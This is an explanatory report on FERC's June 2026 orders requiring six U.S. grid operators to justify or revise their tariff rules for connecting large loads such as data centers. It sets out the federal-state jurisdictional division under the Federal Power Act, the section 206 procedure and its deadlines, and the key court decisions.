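# Federal and state authority in FERC's 2026 orders on connecting data centers to the grid

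## Who regulates electricity in the United States, and how a data center gets connected

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, and the states share authority over electricity in the United States. Broadly, FERC regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale sales, while the states regulate sales to homes and businesses and decide most questions about where power plants can be built. A large data center falls under both because it buys electricity like other businesses but draws so much that the interstate grid may need new lines to serve it. This overlap became a practical problem for developers, utilities and regulators on June 18, 2026, when FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their rules for serving such customers.

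### Generation, wires and sales

Power plants often generate electricity far from where people use it. Transformers raise its voltage so that transmission lines can carry it across a region with small losses, and substations lower the voltage again for the distribution lines that run along streets. A line's voltage is measured in kilovolts (kV). A customer's load, the rate at which it draws power, is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Most customers connect to distribution lines, but one that draws hundreds of megawatts needs more than those lines can carry, so it connects directly to the transmission system.

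Electricity may be sold more than once before it reaches the final user. A sale is wholesale when the owner of a power plant sells to a utility that will resell the power, and retail when the utility sells to the final user. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, which is section 201 of the Federal Power Act, defines a wholesale sale as one "to any person for resale". This definition does not depend on quantity, so a data center that buys as much power as a city is still a retail customer if it uses the power itself.

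### The division in section 201

Congress set the basic division between federal and state authority over electricity in 1935. Section 201(b) of the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over transmission and wholesale sales in interstate commerce, and over the facilities used for either. FERC has no authority over "any other sale of electric energy", which leaves retail sales to the states. Unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, FERC also has no authority over power plants, local distribution lines, lines that carry only intrastate power, or lines whose owner consumes all the power they carry.

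FERC may regulate only wholesale sales of electricity, but its authority over interstate transmission is not limited to wholesale power. Power on its way to a retail customer also travels over interstate lines, and much of the argument about data centers concerns how far FERC's authority over those lines extends toward the customer. The courts have settled part of this question.

Section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act exempts federal, state and municipal bodies from most FERC regulation, along with electric cooperatives that either receive federal rural-electrification loans or sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. FERC therefore did not require the municipal utilities of Cleveland and Hamilton, Ohio, or the East Kentucky Power Cooperative to respond to its June order to PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. But in that order, *Order Instituting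 Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC kept its power to review exempt utilities' transmission rates where they form part of PJM's own rates.

Most of Texas falls outside FERC's authority over wholesale electricity sales. Under section 201(c), electricity is in interstate commerce if it is transmitted from one state and consumed outside that state. Across most of the country, power from different states mixes on connected lines, so even a sale between two companies in the same state normally counts as interstate. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas runs a grid that lies within the state and has only a few controlled links to its neighbors. FERC therefore treats wholesale sales inside that grid as outside interstate commerce and leaves them to Texas. Some federal powers still apply there, including the power to enforce reliability standards. El Paso and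 parts of the Panhandle and east Texas belong to other grids, where FERC has its usual role.

### Who does what

Each state has a commission, usually called a public utility or public service commission, that regulates retail electric service. It approves the rates and terms on which utilities sell to final users and oversees the quality of service. In its June order, FERC said it expects states to continue regulating the terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may sell at retail within the state, and the siting and construction of large customers' projects. In the announcement accompanying the orders, FERC said that states also keep authority over the choice, siting and permitting of power plants.

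States have used this authority in different ways. In many, one utility owns the power plants, lines and meters and has a monopoly on retail sales in its territory. Others, such as Pennsylvania, have split up the business. Utilities overseen by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had to separate generation from the rest of their service. Customers there can buy electricity from competing suppliers, and the local utility still delivers it.

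A transmission owner is the company that owns the high-voltage lines in an area. It is often the local utility or one of its affiliates. Even when the same company fills both roles, the state commission regulates its retail rates and FERC regulates its transmission rates.

A grid operator, formally called a regional transmission organization or an independent system operator, runs the transmission systems of many owners as one but owns none of these lines itself. It also balances supply and demand continuously, administers wholesale markets and plans the regional network. PJM, the operator that matters most for data centers, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia and serves 67 million customers, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026). FERC also regulates the operators for the central states (MISO and SPP), California, New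 England and New York. Much of the Southeast and the West has no grid operator, and utilities there run their own transmission.

FERC regulates these companies through their tariffs, the filed documents that set out their rates and terms of service. Rates must be "just and reasonable", which in practice means that a company may recover its prudent costs and a fair return, but no more. A range of rates can meet this standard. The standard also covers non-price terms and practices that directly affect rates, and companies may not unduly discriminate between customers.

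One of two ways to change a tariff is through section 205 of the Federal Power Act. The utility or grid operator proposes a change and must show that the new terms are just and reasonable. FERC may accept or reject the proposal, but it may not substitute its own tariff merely because it prefers that version.

Under section 206, FERC or a complainant challenges a tariff already in force and must show that it is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC may set a replacement only after making that finding.

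### From site to energization

In a hypothetical example of this sequence, a developer plans a new data center with a peak load of 300 MW on a single site in a PJM state. It will connect to the transmission system at 230 kV and has no power plant on the site. The local investor-owned utility, which also owns the nearby 230 kV lines, will sell it electricity at retail. The state does not require utilities to sell transmission separately to retail customers, and this utility has not offered to. At full load around the clock, the data center would use about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes.

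A developer first chooses a site, looking for land, fiber-optic connections, often water, and above all a strong transmission line with spare capacity. Developers cannot easily tell from outside how much capacity is available, so some approach several utilities about a single project. These duplicate requests have become enough of a problem that utilities must now ask their large customers whether they have filed them elsewhere, according to PJM's (2026) account of its annual review of large-load requests. Local zoning and state siting rules also apply at this stage, and FERC has no role in them.

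The developer then takes its request to the local utility, not to PJM. A company that wants to connect a generator enters a queue that PJM administers under its federal tariff, with three phases of study and a decision point in each. PJM has no queue for customers that only consume power. It relies on utilities to report the load they expect, and each utility has its own forms, thresholds and deadlines. According to industry comments that FERC cites, Delmarva Power proposed a separate class of service in December 2025 for customers of 25 MW or more, with an application process for those expecting at least 50 MW.

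Engineers at the utility next study how the new load would affect the grid. They add 300 MW at the proposed point in a computer model of the network and look for lines that would overload, voltages that would sag, and faults that the existing equipment could not safely interrupt. They repeat the study with important lines or power plants out of service, since the grid has to survive such losses. PJM also does its own studies of the wider region. Its federal tariff has no study provisions specific to large loads, which was FERC's main objection in June.

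Connecting a data center also involves federal paperwork. A utility that already buys transmission service for its customers notifies PJM of the new load and amends its service agreement. A buyer that is new to the system files a formal request for transmission service, which goes into the same queue as the generators. Our 300 MW project takes the first route because the utility is already a PJM customer.

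If the study finds problems, the shared system needs network upgrades, such as a rebuilt line, a larger transformer or new circuit breakers. These are separate from the short line and substation that serve only the data center. In PJM, the transmission owner plans most network upgrades itself and presents them to other interested parties for comment. Plans at 230 kV and above go to the Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee, and plans at lower voltages go to another PJM committee. Upgrades to the 230 kV lines around the invented project would therefore go to the first. PJM checks these local plans only for whether the new facilities would harm the reliability of the wider system, which FERC describes as a "do no harm" test. Where several large loads together strain the regional network, PJM may instead add a regional project to its own plan, and the cost is divided differently.

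The developer also signs a contract with the utility for retail supply, on terms that the state commission has approved or will review. The timing varies, but utilities increasingly want a financial commitment well before construction. In July 2026, Exelon, which owns utilities in several PJM states, cut its count of "high probability" data center load by 40 percent to 11 GW, and its chief financial officer credited agreements that weed out speculative projects (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*).

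In the last step, energization, the utility tests the meters and protective equipment and closes the breakers that connect the site to the grid. The site may not reach full load until much later. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers start well below their eventual demand and use more power as they expand, so a utility may build for 300 MW and deliver much less for some years.

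### Why the utility buys the transmission

The data center usually has no transmission contract with PJM. It buys bundled service from its utility, which means one retail contract covers both the electricity and its delivery. The utility buys the transmission it needs to serve all its retail customers and recovers the cost through its retail rates.

The federal tariff calls a party entitled to buy transmission an Eligible Customer. Under PJM's definition, which FERC quotes, any electric utility qualifies, and so do power marketers, which trade electricity but may not own plants or lines. A retail customer qualifies only if it buys unbundled transmission, meaning transmission sold separately from electricity, and only where the state requires the utility or grid operator to offer that service or the transmission owner offers it voluntarily. The 300 MW project meets neither condition, so the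 utility is the Eligible Customer. In a state that lets customers choose their supplier, the supplier may buy the transmission, but choosing a supplier does not by itself make a data center a transmission customer.

This arrangement suits the way PJM sells its main product, network service, which lets a buyer draw on a portfolio of power plants to serve all its load in the region. The charge depends on how much power that load draws at the time of peak demand. If the data center is running at 300 MW in that hour, it adds 300 MW to the quantity on which the utility pays. The developer sees the effect only in its retail bill, which is set under a state tariff. If the developer objects to how the utility handled the transmission side of its request, its complaint concerns a federally regulated service that the utility buys.

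### Why the old division is under strain

For a long time this caused little trouble, because new retail customers were small compared with the grid and total demand hardly grew. In 2021 PJM expected summer peak demand to rise by 0.3 percent a year, but in 2026 it forecast growth of 3.6 percent a year over ten years (Behr, 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*).

In the June order, FERC relied on a slightly older PJM projection that peak load would grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the growth. That is equivalent to a hundred projects like the invented one, on a system whose record summer peak, which PJM dates to 2006, was 165 GW. The newer forecast, which PJM (2026) published on January 14, is lower through 2032, partly because PJM began requiring firm commitments before counting near-term projects in full. But the forecast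 for 2030 fell by only 875 MW, and PJM still expects the summer peak to reach 222,106 MW in 2036, 65,733 MW more than in 2026.

These numbers are uncertain because they rest on utilities' reports, which utilities have been revising downward. By November, after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, PJM's planned emergency purchase of new generating capacity for data centers had shrunk from an initial target of 6,800 MW to perhaps as little as 630 MW, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). PJM will publish its next long-term forecast in January 2027, and it could well be lower again. Still, PJM (2026) reports that demand is already outpacing new supply, and it expects a peak of about 147,500 MW in the coming winter, which would be a winter record.

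Growth is also very uneven, so averages don't show its effect on a single utility. The PJM region has 35 percent of the data center capacity operating or under construction in North America, according to Charles River Associates' *LAS Meeting* (2026), a consultant's presentation to PJM. AES Ohio told FERC that it expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak. A utility that commits to serving retail customers on that scale is in effect making decisions about the interstate grid. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the Dominion zone, which is mostly in Virginia, led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Customers in other states, whose rates Virginia's commission does not set, may pay part of such costs.

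State regulators also depend on FERC. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission has a statutory duty to see that local utilities provide reliable and reasonable service. Since the state separated generation from delivery, however, it has relied for its power supply on PJM's markets, which FERC regulates. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that wholesale power costs in those markets rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that PJM's independent market monitor had reviewed by August, and that data center load made up 9 percent of the total. A state commission can argue about such costs at PJM and at FERC, but it cannot set the wholesale price that its own retail customers ultimately pay.

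## What FERC ordered on June 18, 2026, and what force the orders have

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six separate orders, one to each grid operator under its authority, rather than a national rule on data centers. None of the orders changed a federal tariff that day. Each opened a case under section 206 of the Federal Power Act with a preliminary finding that the operator's tariff appears unlawful because it lacks adequate provisions for large loads. The operator and its transmission owners then had to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it.

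The cases run separately, each with its own docket (FERC's file for a case), and anyone who wants to read the filings or comment on them needs the docket number. The law firm Husch Blackwell lists the numbers as EL26-67 for PJM, EL26-68 for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), EL26-69 for the New York operator (NYISO), EL26-70 for the Midcontinent operator (MISO), EL26-71 for the California operator (CAISO) and EL26-72 for ISO New England.

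### From the Energy Secretary's request to the orders

The orders grew out of a request from Energy Secretary Chris Wright. FERC is formally part of the Energy Department but makes its own decisions. The Secretary cannot write FERC's rules, but Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act allows the Secretary to propose one and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must consider the proposal and take final action, but may adopt, change or reject it.

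FERC has accepted some Energy Department requests and rejected others. According to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal site, it declined to adopt the department's 2017 proposal on grid resilience. When the department asked it in August 2025 to end a proceeding on natural gas policy, FERC complied within 14 days.

Wright sent the large-load proposal on October 23, 2025 and asked for final action by April 2026. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC calls a "pre-proposal" because the agency uses it to ask questions before proposing a rule. Even if FERC had embraced it in full, the agency would normally still have issued a proposed rule, taken another round of comments and then issued a final rule. The proposal generally covered loads above 20 MW. In it, Wright asked whether customers that agree to cut their power use could get a study within 60 days, and whether large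 loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. He also asserted federal authority over the connection itself, which worried state regulators.

FERC's *Notice Inviting Comments* (2025) opened the proposal to public comment four days later, and the responses ran to more than 3,500 pages. On April 16, 2026, FERC postponed its decision, promising in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) to act by the end of June but not specifying whether by a rule or by some other means. The commissioners agreed with Wright that reform was urgent, and pointed to what they had already done in individual cases. In December 2025 they had ordered PJM to write rules for co-located loads, and in January 2026 they had approved SPP's new study process for large loads. They also encouraged utilities to propose their own tariff changes under section 205 without waiting for June. FERC noted in its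 June order that PJM had filed none on these issues.

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders in six new dockets and left the rulemaking docket open. It neither adopted nor rejected the Energy Department's proposal, although Chairman Laura Swett presented the orders as delivering what Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked for. Commissioner Judy Chang noted in her concurrence that FERC did not rely on the department's broad claim of authority. Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that FERC had done less than the Trump administration wanted but had put grid operators on a "short leash".

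### What the operators must address

In its announcement of the orders, FERC grouped the reforms into five categories. The list is broadly the same for each operator, but FERC adjusted each order to the region's existing rules and the work already under way.

| Subject | What the operator must add, or justify leaving out | Main regional differences |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and studies | An application and study process for large loads, including a look at technologies that get more out of existing lines | SPP has had such a process since January 2026. Operators and transmission owners divide the planning work differently in each region. |
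| Cost shifting | Public information on the cost of network upgrades, and a standard cost recovery agreement | Existing rules on cost allocation and disclosure differ. |
| Co-location and on-site generation | Clear terms for co-located loads and for loads with generation of their own | The PJM order leaves this out, because PJM has a separate case on co-location. |
| Flexible loads | Transmission services for loads willing to limit their use of the grid | CAISO does not offer the traditional federal transmission services. SPP gained a conditional service for large loads on June 5, 2026. |
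| Generators near large loads | A way to study a power plant that limits its output to the needs of a nearby or co-located large load | FERC drew on a process it had already approved for SPP. |

FERC also required each operator to submit an informational report within 30 days on how it would ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. The report had to describe the proposals under discussion and give a schedule for them. FERC did not order anyone to build or buy a power plant.

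Even the definition of a large load may vary by region. FERC suggested that PJM use a threshold of 50 MW for loads connected above 69 kV. SPP's existing definition also includes loads of 10 MW or more connected at 69 kV or below, so a 20 MW factory on a 69 kV line would be a large load in SPP but not under the definition suggested to PJM. FERC was more uniform about co-located load. It proposed nearly the same definition in the ISO New England order that it had settled on in the earlier PJM case. The MISO order also has a part on co-location and on-site generation, according to the outline in *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026), a presentation from the Organization of MISO States, the region's group of state regulators.

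The SPP process that FERC approved is an example that other grid operators need not copy exactly. FERC told PJM that it did not expect an identical process for power plants near large loads, and that the lack of one did not in itself make PJM's tariff unlawful. FERC was concerned that PJM had no tailored process at all.

Under the operative text of FERC's order, PJM must either justify a tariff without cost recovery agreements or explain what would fix the problem. Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026) similarly describes the New England order as a direction to show why the tariff is lawful without such an agreement. The commissioners' separate statements can make the reforms sound more settled than they are. Commissioner David Rosner wrote that the orders "require" cost recovery agreements, though he added that he would welcome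 other ways to protect consumers.

### How a section 206 case works

A show cause order comes early in a case. FERC has made only a preliminary finding, based largely on comments about the Energy Department proposal, and may still conclude that a tariff is lawful. Under section 206, FERC bears the burden of proof when it opens the case itself, so the operator does not have to prove its tariff lawful, although the order's name suggests that it does.

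The operator can defend the existing tariff or explain which changes would fix the defects if FERC found the tariff unlawful. FERC strongly encouraged the operators to file their own changes under section 205 instead. FERC would then not have to prove the old tariff unlawful, and the operator would keep more control over the result. This can also be faster, because FERC ordinarily has 60 days to act on a section 205 filing.

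Other interested parties get 30 days to comment on the operator's response. They may address whether the existing tariff is lawful, what should replace it, or both.

If the case goes to a decision under section 206, FERC can impose new terms only if it finds that the existing tariff is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory and that the replacement is just and reasonable. If it cannot support the first finding, the existing tariff stays in force, even if the alternative is better. Once it has made that finding, the commission may write the new terms itself or direct the operator to draft them for FERC's review.

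FERC did some of each in PJM's separate case on co-located loads, which began with a show cause order on February 20, 2025. On December 18, 2025, FERC found the tariff unlawful, partly because it had no transmission service for co-located loads willing to limit their draw from the grid. FERC told PJM to revise the tariff and create three new services, and took further written arguments on their terms. On June 18, 2026, the same day as the six orders, FERC accepted part of PJM's draft, rejected part, set certain terms for the new services itself and told PJM to file again. The finding came about ten months after the case began, and these terms came about sixteen months after it began. At that pace, the six new cases would reach findings around April 2027 and replacement terms around October 2027, though FERC could finish sooner by accepting the operators' own proposals.

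A section 206 case also has a refund effective date. If FERC finds that customers have paid too much, it can order refunds for up to 15 months from that date. The date must fall between the day notice of the case is published in the Federal Register and five months later. In the PJM case, FERC chose the day of publication, which gives customers the most protection. Refunds may not matter much here, because most of the suspected defects are missing procedures and services rather than excessive charges.

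### The deadlines

The law firm McGuireWoods gives calendar dates for the main deadlines, moving weekend deadlines to the following Monday. RMI, an energy research group, gives the later dates for an operator that obtains a pause, which FERC calls an abeyance.

- July 9 (21 days): last day to ask to join a case as a party
- July 20 (30 days): operators' reports on generation
- August 3 (45 days): last day for an operator to request an abeyance
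- August 17 (60 days): responses without an abeyance, followed by other parties' comments by September 16
- November 15: responses after a full 90-day abeyance, followed by comments by December 15

FERC offered the abeyance so that operators could work out section 205 filings with utilities, customers and others in their regions. An operator could request an abeyance for the whole case or for some subjects, but FERC expected a detailed description of the planned filing and its date. It also warned that it would view any request for an extension "with great disfavor". Patel reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) that five operators had filed tariff reforms by November 19, which is consistent with the longer timetable.

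### What changed for a data center

Very little changed for most data center developers on June 18. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not amend any tariff or prescribe rules that the operators must adopt. A developer in PJM still applied to the local utility, on that utility's forms and schedule, and still bought retail service under a state tariff. FERC mentioned studies that take 60 to 90 days only in describing what PJM's tariff lacks, so a developer whose study takes six months cannot yet require anyone to finish it within 90 days.

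FERC also wrote that it wanted prospective reforms and did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. It said any new tariff provisions should allow a reasonable time to finish agreements that are close to completion when the operator files those provisions, so the filing date matters more than June 18 for a developer in the middle of negotiations.

PJM proposed to revamp its interconnection process in November (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). If the hypothetical 300 MW project had a nearly finished agreement by then, PJM's proposal should give its developer reasonable time to sign. The developer of a similar project who first approached the utility that month has no comparable assurance.

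The orders gave a utility negotiating a contract with a developer in the summer of 2026 reason to think that a new federal tariff might require a minimum payment toward transmission costs, and the utility could ask the developer to cover it. The orders also let developers argue about the transmission service that utilities buy on their behalf, by intervening in the cases and commenting on the operators' responses.

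A separate order that FERC issued the same day did set terms for new transmission services for co-located data centers in PJM. That order does not cover the 300 MW project, which has no power plant on its site.

### Why FERC chose six orders over one rule

A federal agency can usually choose between issuing a rule for a whole industry and issuing orders to individual companies. In her concurrence to FERC's PJM order, Swett cited court decisions supporting this, and she acknowledged that FERC may base an industry-wide rule on general findings about a systemic problem. FERC's choice between a rule and individual orders was therefore mostly a matter of policy.

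Swett argued that the regions differed more than they had in October. For example, SPP already had an approved process for large loads, while other operators were still discussing theirs. The regions also divided work differently between operators and transmission owners. Swett said separate cases would let FERC account for these differences and let the operators, who know their own systems best, propose solutions before FERC decided anything.

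Swett also thought a rule would take too long. After FERC issues a final rule, each utility or grid operator has to file tariff changes to carry it out, often in several rounds. Order No. 2023, a rule on connecting generators, began with an advance notice in July 2021, and the tariff stage was still incomplete in June 2026. In November 2016, FERC proposed the rule that became Order No. 2222, which lets groups of small energy resources take part in wholesale markets. The tariff filings for that rule were arguably finished only in May 2026. Swett expected a rule on large loads to bring years of delay, though she did not predict that it would take as long as these two.

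The PJM co-location case gives her argument some support. It took sixteen months, much less than five years, though PJM still had more to file at the end. But that case involved one operator, and FERC now has six cases to decide at about the same time.

Separate orders also depend on the operators to propose adequate terms. In his concurrence, Commissioner David LaCerte mostly warned of what would happen if they did not. He told PJM that filing first gave it real advantages, including the broad range of proposals that FERC can accept under section 205. If PJM failed to file an adequate proposal and FERC found its tariff unlawful, FERC would end up "dictating the solutions for you". LaCerte also said he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball". One commissioner cannot commit the other four, and FERC would still have to make both findings that section 206 requires and stay within its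 authority. Even so, operators have reason to take the warning seriously, because section 206 obliges FERC to set lawful terms once it has found the old ones unlawful, and FERC had just done so for some of PJM's co-location services.

There is a reasonable case for a national rule, which could have covered utilities that belong to no grid operator and given companies that build in several regions one set of procedures to learn. The Energy Department had proposed standard interconnection procedures and agreements for large loads. Google told FERC that nationwide rules for connecting generators near large loads would bring new generation online faster. With six separate tariffs, a developer comparing sites in Ohio and Oklahoma may face different definitions, deposits and deadlines even after the reforms.

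A rulemaking would also have let the commissioners talk more freely. The six cases are subject to ex parte rules, which restrict commissioners' private discussions with people who have an interest in the outcome. Chang pointed out that these limits also cover discussions with state regulators, whose decisions directly affect many of the utilities that must comply. FERC will therefore have to learn more from written filings and less from informal conversation. Chang still supported the orders and urged interested parties in each region to put their views on the record.

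Swett replied to the call for uniformity that a national rule would have had to allow for regional differences anyway, which would have added steps. This seems right for the study process, because the operators divide the work so differently. That reasoning does not help customers in regions where the June orders do not apply.

### Regions and owners outside the orders

According to Swett, the six markets cover nearly two-thirds of the load subject to FERC-regulated rates. The rest is mainly in the Southeast and much of the West. Swett acknowledged that large loads cause similar problems there and encouraged utilities to file their own reforms, but FERC did not order them to. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that a rulemaking or other action for these regions remains possible.

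For now, FERC deals with these regions largely one filing at a time. As FERC recounted in April, it has rejected some proposals related to large loads, including one from Duke Energy Carolinas that failed to allocate costs reasonably and one from Tri-State, a power cooperative in the West, that exceeded FERC's jurisdiction. A developer in Duke's territory in the Carolinas has no equivalent of the PJM docket to follow, so it has to look at Duke's federal tariff and the state commission's requirements.

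The law firm White & Case says the rulemaking docket, RM26-4, is still open for action in these regions. Between June and early December, FERC does not appear to have issued a proposed rule or a set of show cause orders for utilities outside the grid operators. FERC's page on the docket, last updated on July 22, 2026, lists nothing later than the April promise to act.

The orders also don't apply to every utility in the six regions, because public and cooperative utilities are exempt. In PJM the exemption covers five transmission owners, though a revised PJM tariff could still affect a data center served by one of them.

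The orders do not cover most of Texas, but its regulators were working on the same problem. On June 18 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a transitional process for certain connection requests of 75 MW or more, Linklaters reports. The Texas grid operator will evaluate these requests in batches to avoid the delays caused by handling them individually.

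## How to tell whether a matter is federal or state

A data center that uses its own power is a retail customer, but FERC can still regulate part of what is needed to serve it. The Federal Power Act divides federal and state authority mainly by activity, so whether a rule is a federal or state matter depends mainly on what it regulates. A contract for a single site may contain some terms that fall under FERC's authority and others that fall under the state commission's, so it is safest to consider each term separately. FERC's June order to PJM similarly addressed the agency's jurisdiction separately for transmission service, cost shifting and power plants that serve nearby large loads.

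### Four questions, in order

Section 201(b) gives FERC "the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce" as well as wholesale sales. It leaves retail sales, power plants and "facilities used in local distribution" to the states, though Congress can make exceptions for the facilities. Sections 205 and 206 extend FERC's authority to rules and practices "affecting" the rates it regulates. Read with the court decisions, these phrases yield four questions:

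1. Is the matter interstate transmission or a wholesale sale? If so, it is within FERC's authority, even when the power is on its way to a retail customer.
2. If not, is it a rule or practice that directly affects a rate for interstate transmission or wholesale power? An indirect effect is not enough.
3. If the answer to either question is yes, would FERC's rule still set the terms of a retail sale, or regulate a facility or decision that section 201(b) leaves to the states? FERC may not set retail terms for any reason. The limit on facilities is less absolute.
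4. If a state made the rule, does it replace a rate that FERC regulates, or aim directly at a market that FERC regulates? If so, federal law overrides it.

Most disputes are about the third question. Almost anything FERC does to transmission or wholesale power eventually affects retail customers, so the courts have had to distinguish rules that only affect retail service from rules that regulate it.

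### Transmission to retail customers

The leading case on transmission arose from Order No. 888, a national rule that FERC issued in 1996. FERC had found that utilities were using their ownership of transmission lines to give rival power sellers inferior access or none. It ordered utilities to price wholesale transmission separately from power and to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own. It applied a similar requirement to retail transmission where a state or utility had already unbundled it from power sales, but not where utilities still sold the two to retail customers as a bundle.

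In *New York et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission et al* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two challenges to how FERC regulated transmission to retail customers. New York and other states argued that FERC had no authority to regulate any of this transmission, while Enron, then a large power trader, argued that FERC should have regulated all of it.

All nine justices rejected New York's challenge. The statute limits FERC's authority over sales to wholesale sales but puts no such limit on transmission, so FERC could regulate unbundled transmission to a retail customer. New York asked the justices to presume that Congress had not meant to displace state law, but they said this presumption applies when a state law conflicts with a federal one. When the question is whether Congress gave an agency a power, a court reads the statute without a presumption either way.

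New York also argued that Congress passed the 1935 statute only to fill a gap left by a 1927 Supreme Court decision, which held that neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could regulate a wholesale sale of electricity across their border. The justices agreed that the statute filled that gap but found that it also covered interstate transmission, which the 1927 case had not involved.

Whether a matter is federal or state depends on the detailed list in section 201(b) of the statute. Opponents of federal claims still cite section 201(a), which appears to favor the states because it says that federal regulation extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States". The U.S. Supreme Court treated that language as a general statement of policy that cannot defeat a specific grant of authority. It said the same in 2016, when a trade association of power producers raised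 the argument.

The justices rejected Enron's challenge six to three, upholding FERC's decision not to regulate bundled retail transmission. FERC had been trying to fix discrimination in wholesale markets and considered its remedy sufficient, and the majority accepted that going further would raise difficult questions about state authority over retail sales. But the majority assumed without deciding that FERC could regulate bundled retail transmission. It added that if FERC investigated the retail market and found undue discrimination, section 206 would require a remedy, which might well include regulating that transmission.

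Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters on this point, thought the statute settled the question because it distinguishes interstate from intrastate transmission and never mentions bundling. Power spreads over every available path in a connected network, so nobody can separate the flows that serve bundled customers from the rest. Thomas objected that under FERC's approach a state or a utility could change the extent of federal authority by changing how it sells service. Even so, he would only have sent the matter back for a better explanation.

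The hypothetical 300 MW project buys bundled service, and the decision lets FERC leave the transmission part of that service to the states. No justice wrote that FERC lacked the power to regulate that part.

### Delivery over local lines

A year later FERC lost a case about local distribution, the final stage of delivering power to customers. The Midwest grid operator, now called MISO, had filed a federal tariff that could be read to let unbundled retail customers buy local distribution as well as transmission under it. FERC accepted the tariff. Detroit Edison objected that its customers could use it to avoid charges Michigan's commission had imposed for stranded costs, which are past investments a utility can no longer recover once customers buy their power elsewhere.

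FERC argued that it had authority over every service on the local lines because they also carried wholesale power. Judge Sentelle (2003), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Detroit Edison Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, replied that the statute excludes facilities used in local distribution from FERC's authority, and that FERC was rewriting it to exclude only those used exclusively for local distribution. FERC also pointed out that retail customers could use the tariff only where a state had unbundled retail service or a utility had offered it voluntarily. The court answered that a state does not give up authority over local distribution by unbundling retail service.

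The decision concerns retail service over local distribution lines. If a city utility uses the same lines to receive power for resale, that service is wholesale and remains under federal jurisdiction. The same lines can therefore carry retail service under a state tariff and wholesale service under a federal tariff.

This makes it important to know which lines are local. Sentelle faulted FERC for ignoring the seven-factor test that it had set out in Order No. 888. Under that test, local distribution lines normally:

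- are close to retail customers
- are mainly radial, branching outward instead of forming a loop
- receive power and rarely, if ever, send it back
- do not pass power on to another market
- serve a fairly small area
- have meters where they meet the transmission system
- operate at reduced voltage

Voltage is only one of the seven, which means that a line's rating in kilovolts does not settle its legal status by itself.

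In Order No. 888, FERC also affirmed that states have authority over the service of delivering electricity to end users, even where no local distribution facilities can be identified. FERC wanted to ensure that states could still collect stranded costs from customers who might otherwise avoid them. But a factory or data center connected directly to a transmission line is the obvious example of a customer with no local distribution facilities, so a state commission can quote this statement to support its claim of authority over delivery to such a customer.

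### Connections for generators and wholesale buyers

In a 2000 order on Tennessee Power, FERC held that interconnection is an element of transmission service, and that a generator may ask to be connected without also asking for delivery of its power. FERC handled generators' connection agreements case by case for some years, then decided this was inefficient. In Order No. 2003, it required transmission providers to use a standard agreement for generators larger than 20 MW, partly to stop providers from favoring their affiliates' power plants.

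Four utilities, six state agencies and the national association of state utility commissions challenged the rule. They argued that it covered connections to lines that also served local distribution, so the precedent in *Detroit Edison* controlled. Judge Williams, writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the rule in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007). He reasoned that an interconnection is a relationship between parties concerning electricity that flows over facilities, rather than a facility itself, and that FERC may set its terms when the underlying transaction is federal. The rule applied to a connection to a local line only if a federal tariff already covered the line and the generator was connecting in order to sell at wholesale.

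Williams called the case the inverse of Detroit Edison because FERC already regulated every transaction under Order No. 2003. The ruling was about power plants that sell at wholesale, so it does not decide whether FERC may also set the terms on which a retail customer connects.

The court made other rulings that matter for large loads. It accepted that FERC's rule affected the engineering and construction of equipment, because FERC must be able to stop utilities from running up unreasonable costs. It let FERC regulate a utility's share of a line it owned jointly with a body exempt from federal regulation. FERC's rule also required a utility that uses eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use, to connect its affiliates' plants to do the same for independent plants. The court upheld this requirement, but states stayed free to stop granting utilities that power. The court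 also upheld FERC's division of costs, under which the generator pays for equipment up to the point where it joins the grid, and the transmission provider is ultimately responsible for network upgrades at or beyond that point.

FERC has applied its view of interconnection to some customers that draw power as well as to those that produce it. Its 2004 and 2006 orders on Pacific Gas and Electric dealt with connecting wholesale load, which is the demand of a buyer, such as a city utility or a rural cooperative, that takes power from the grid and resells it to its own customers. On an engineer's diagram, wholesale load can look just like a data center, since both are large blocks of demand connected to a high-voltage line.

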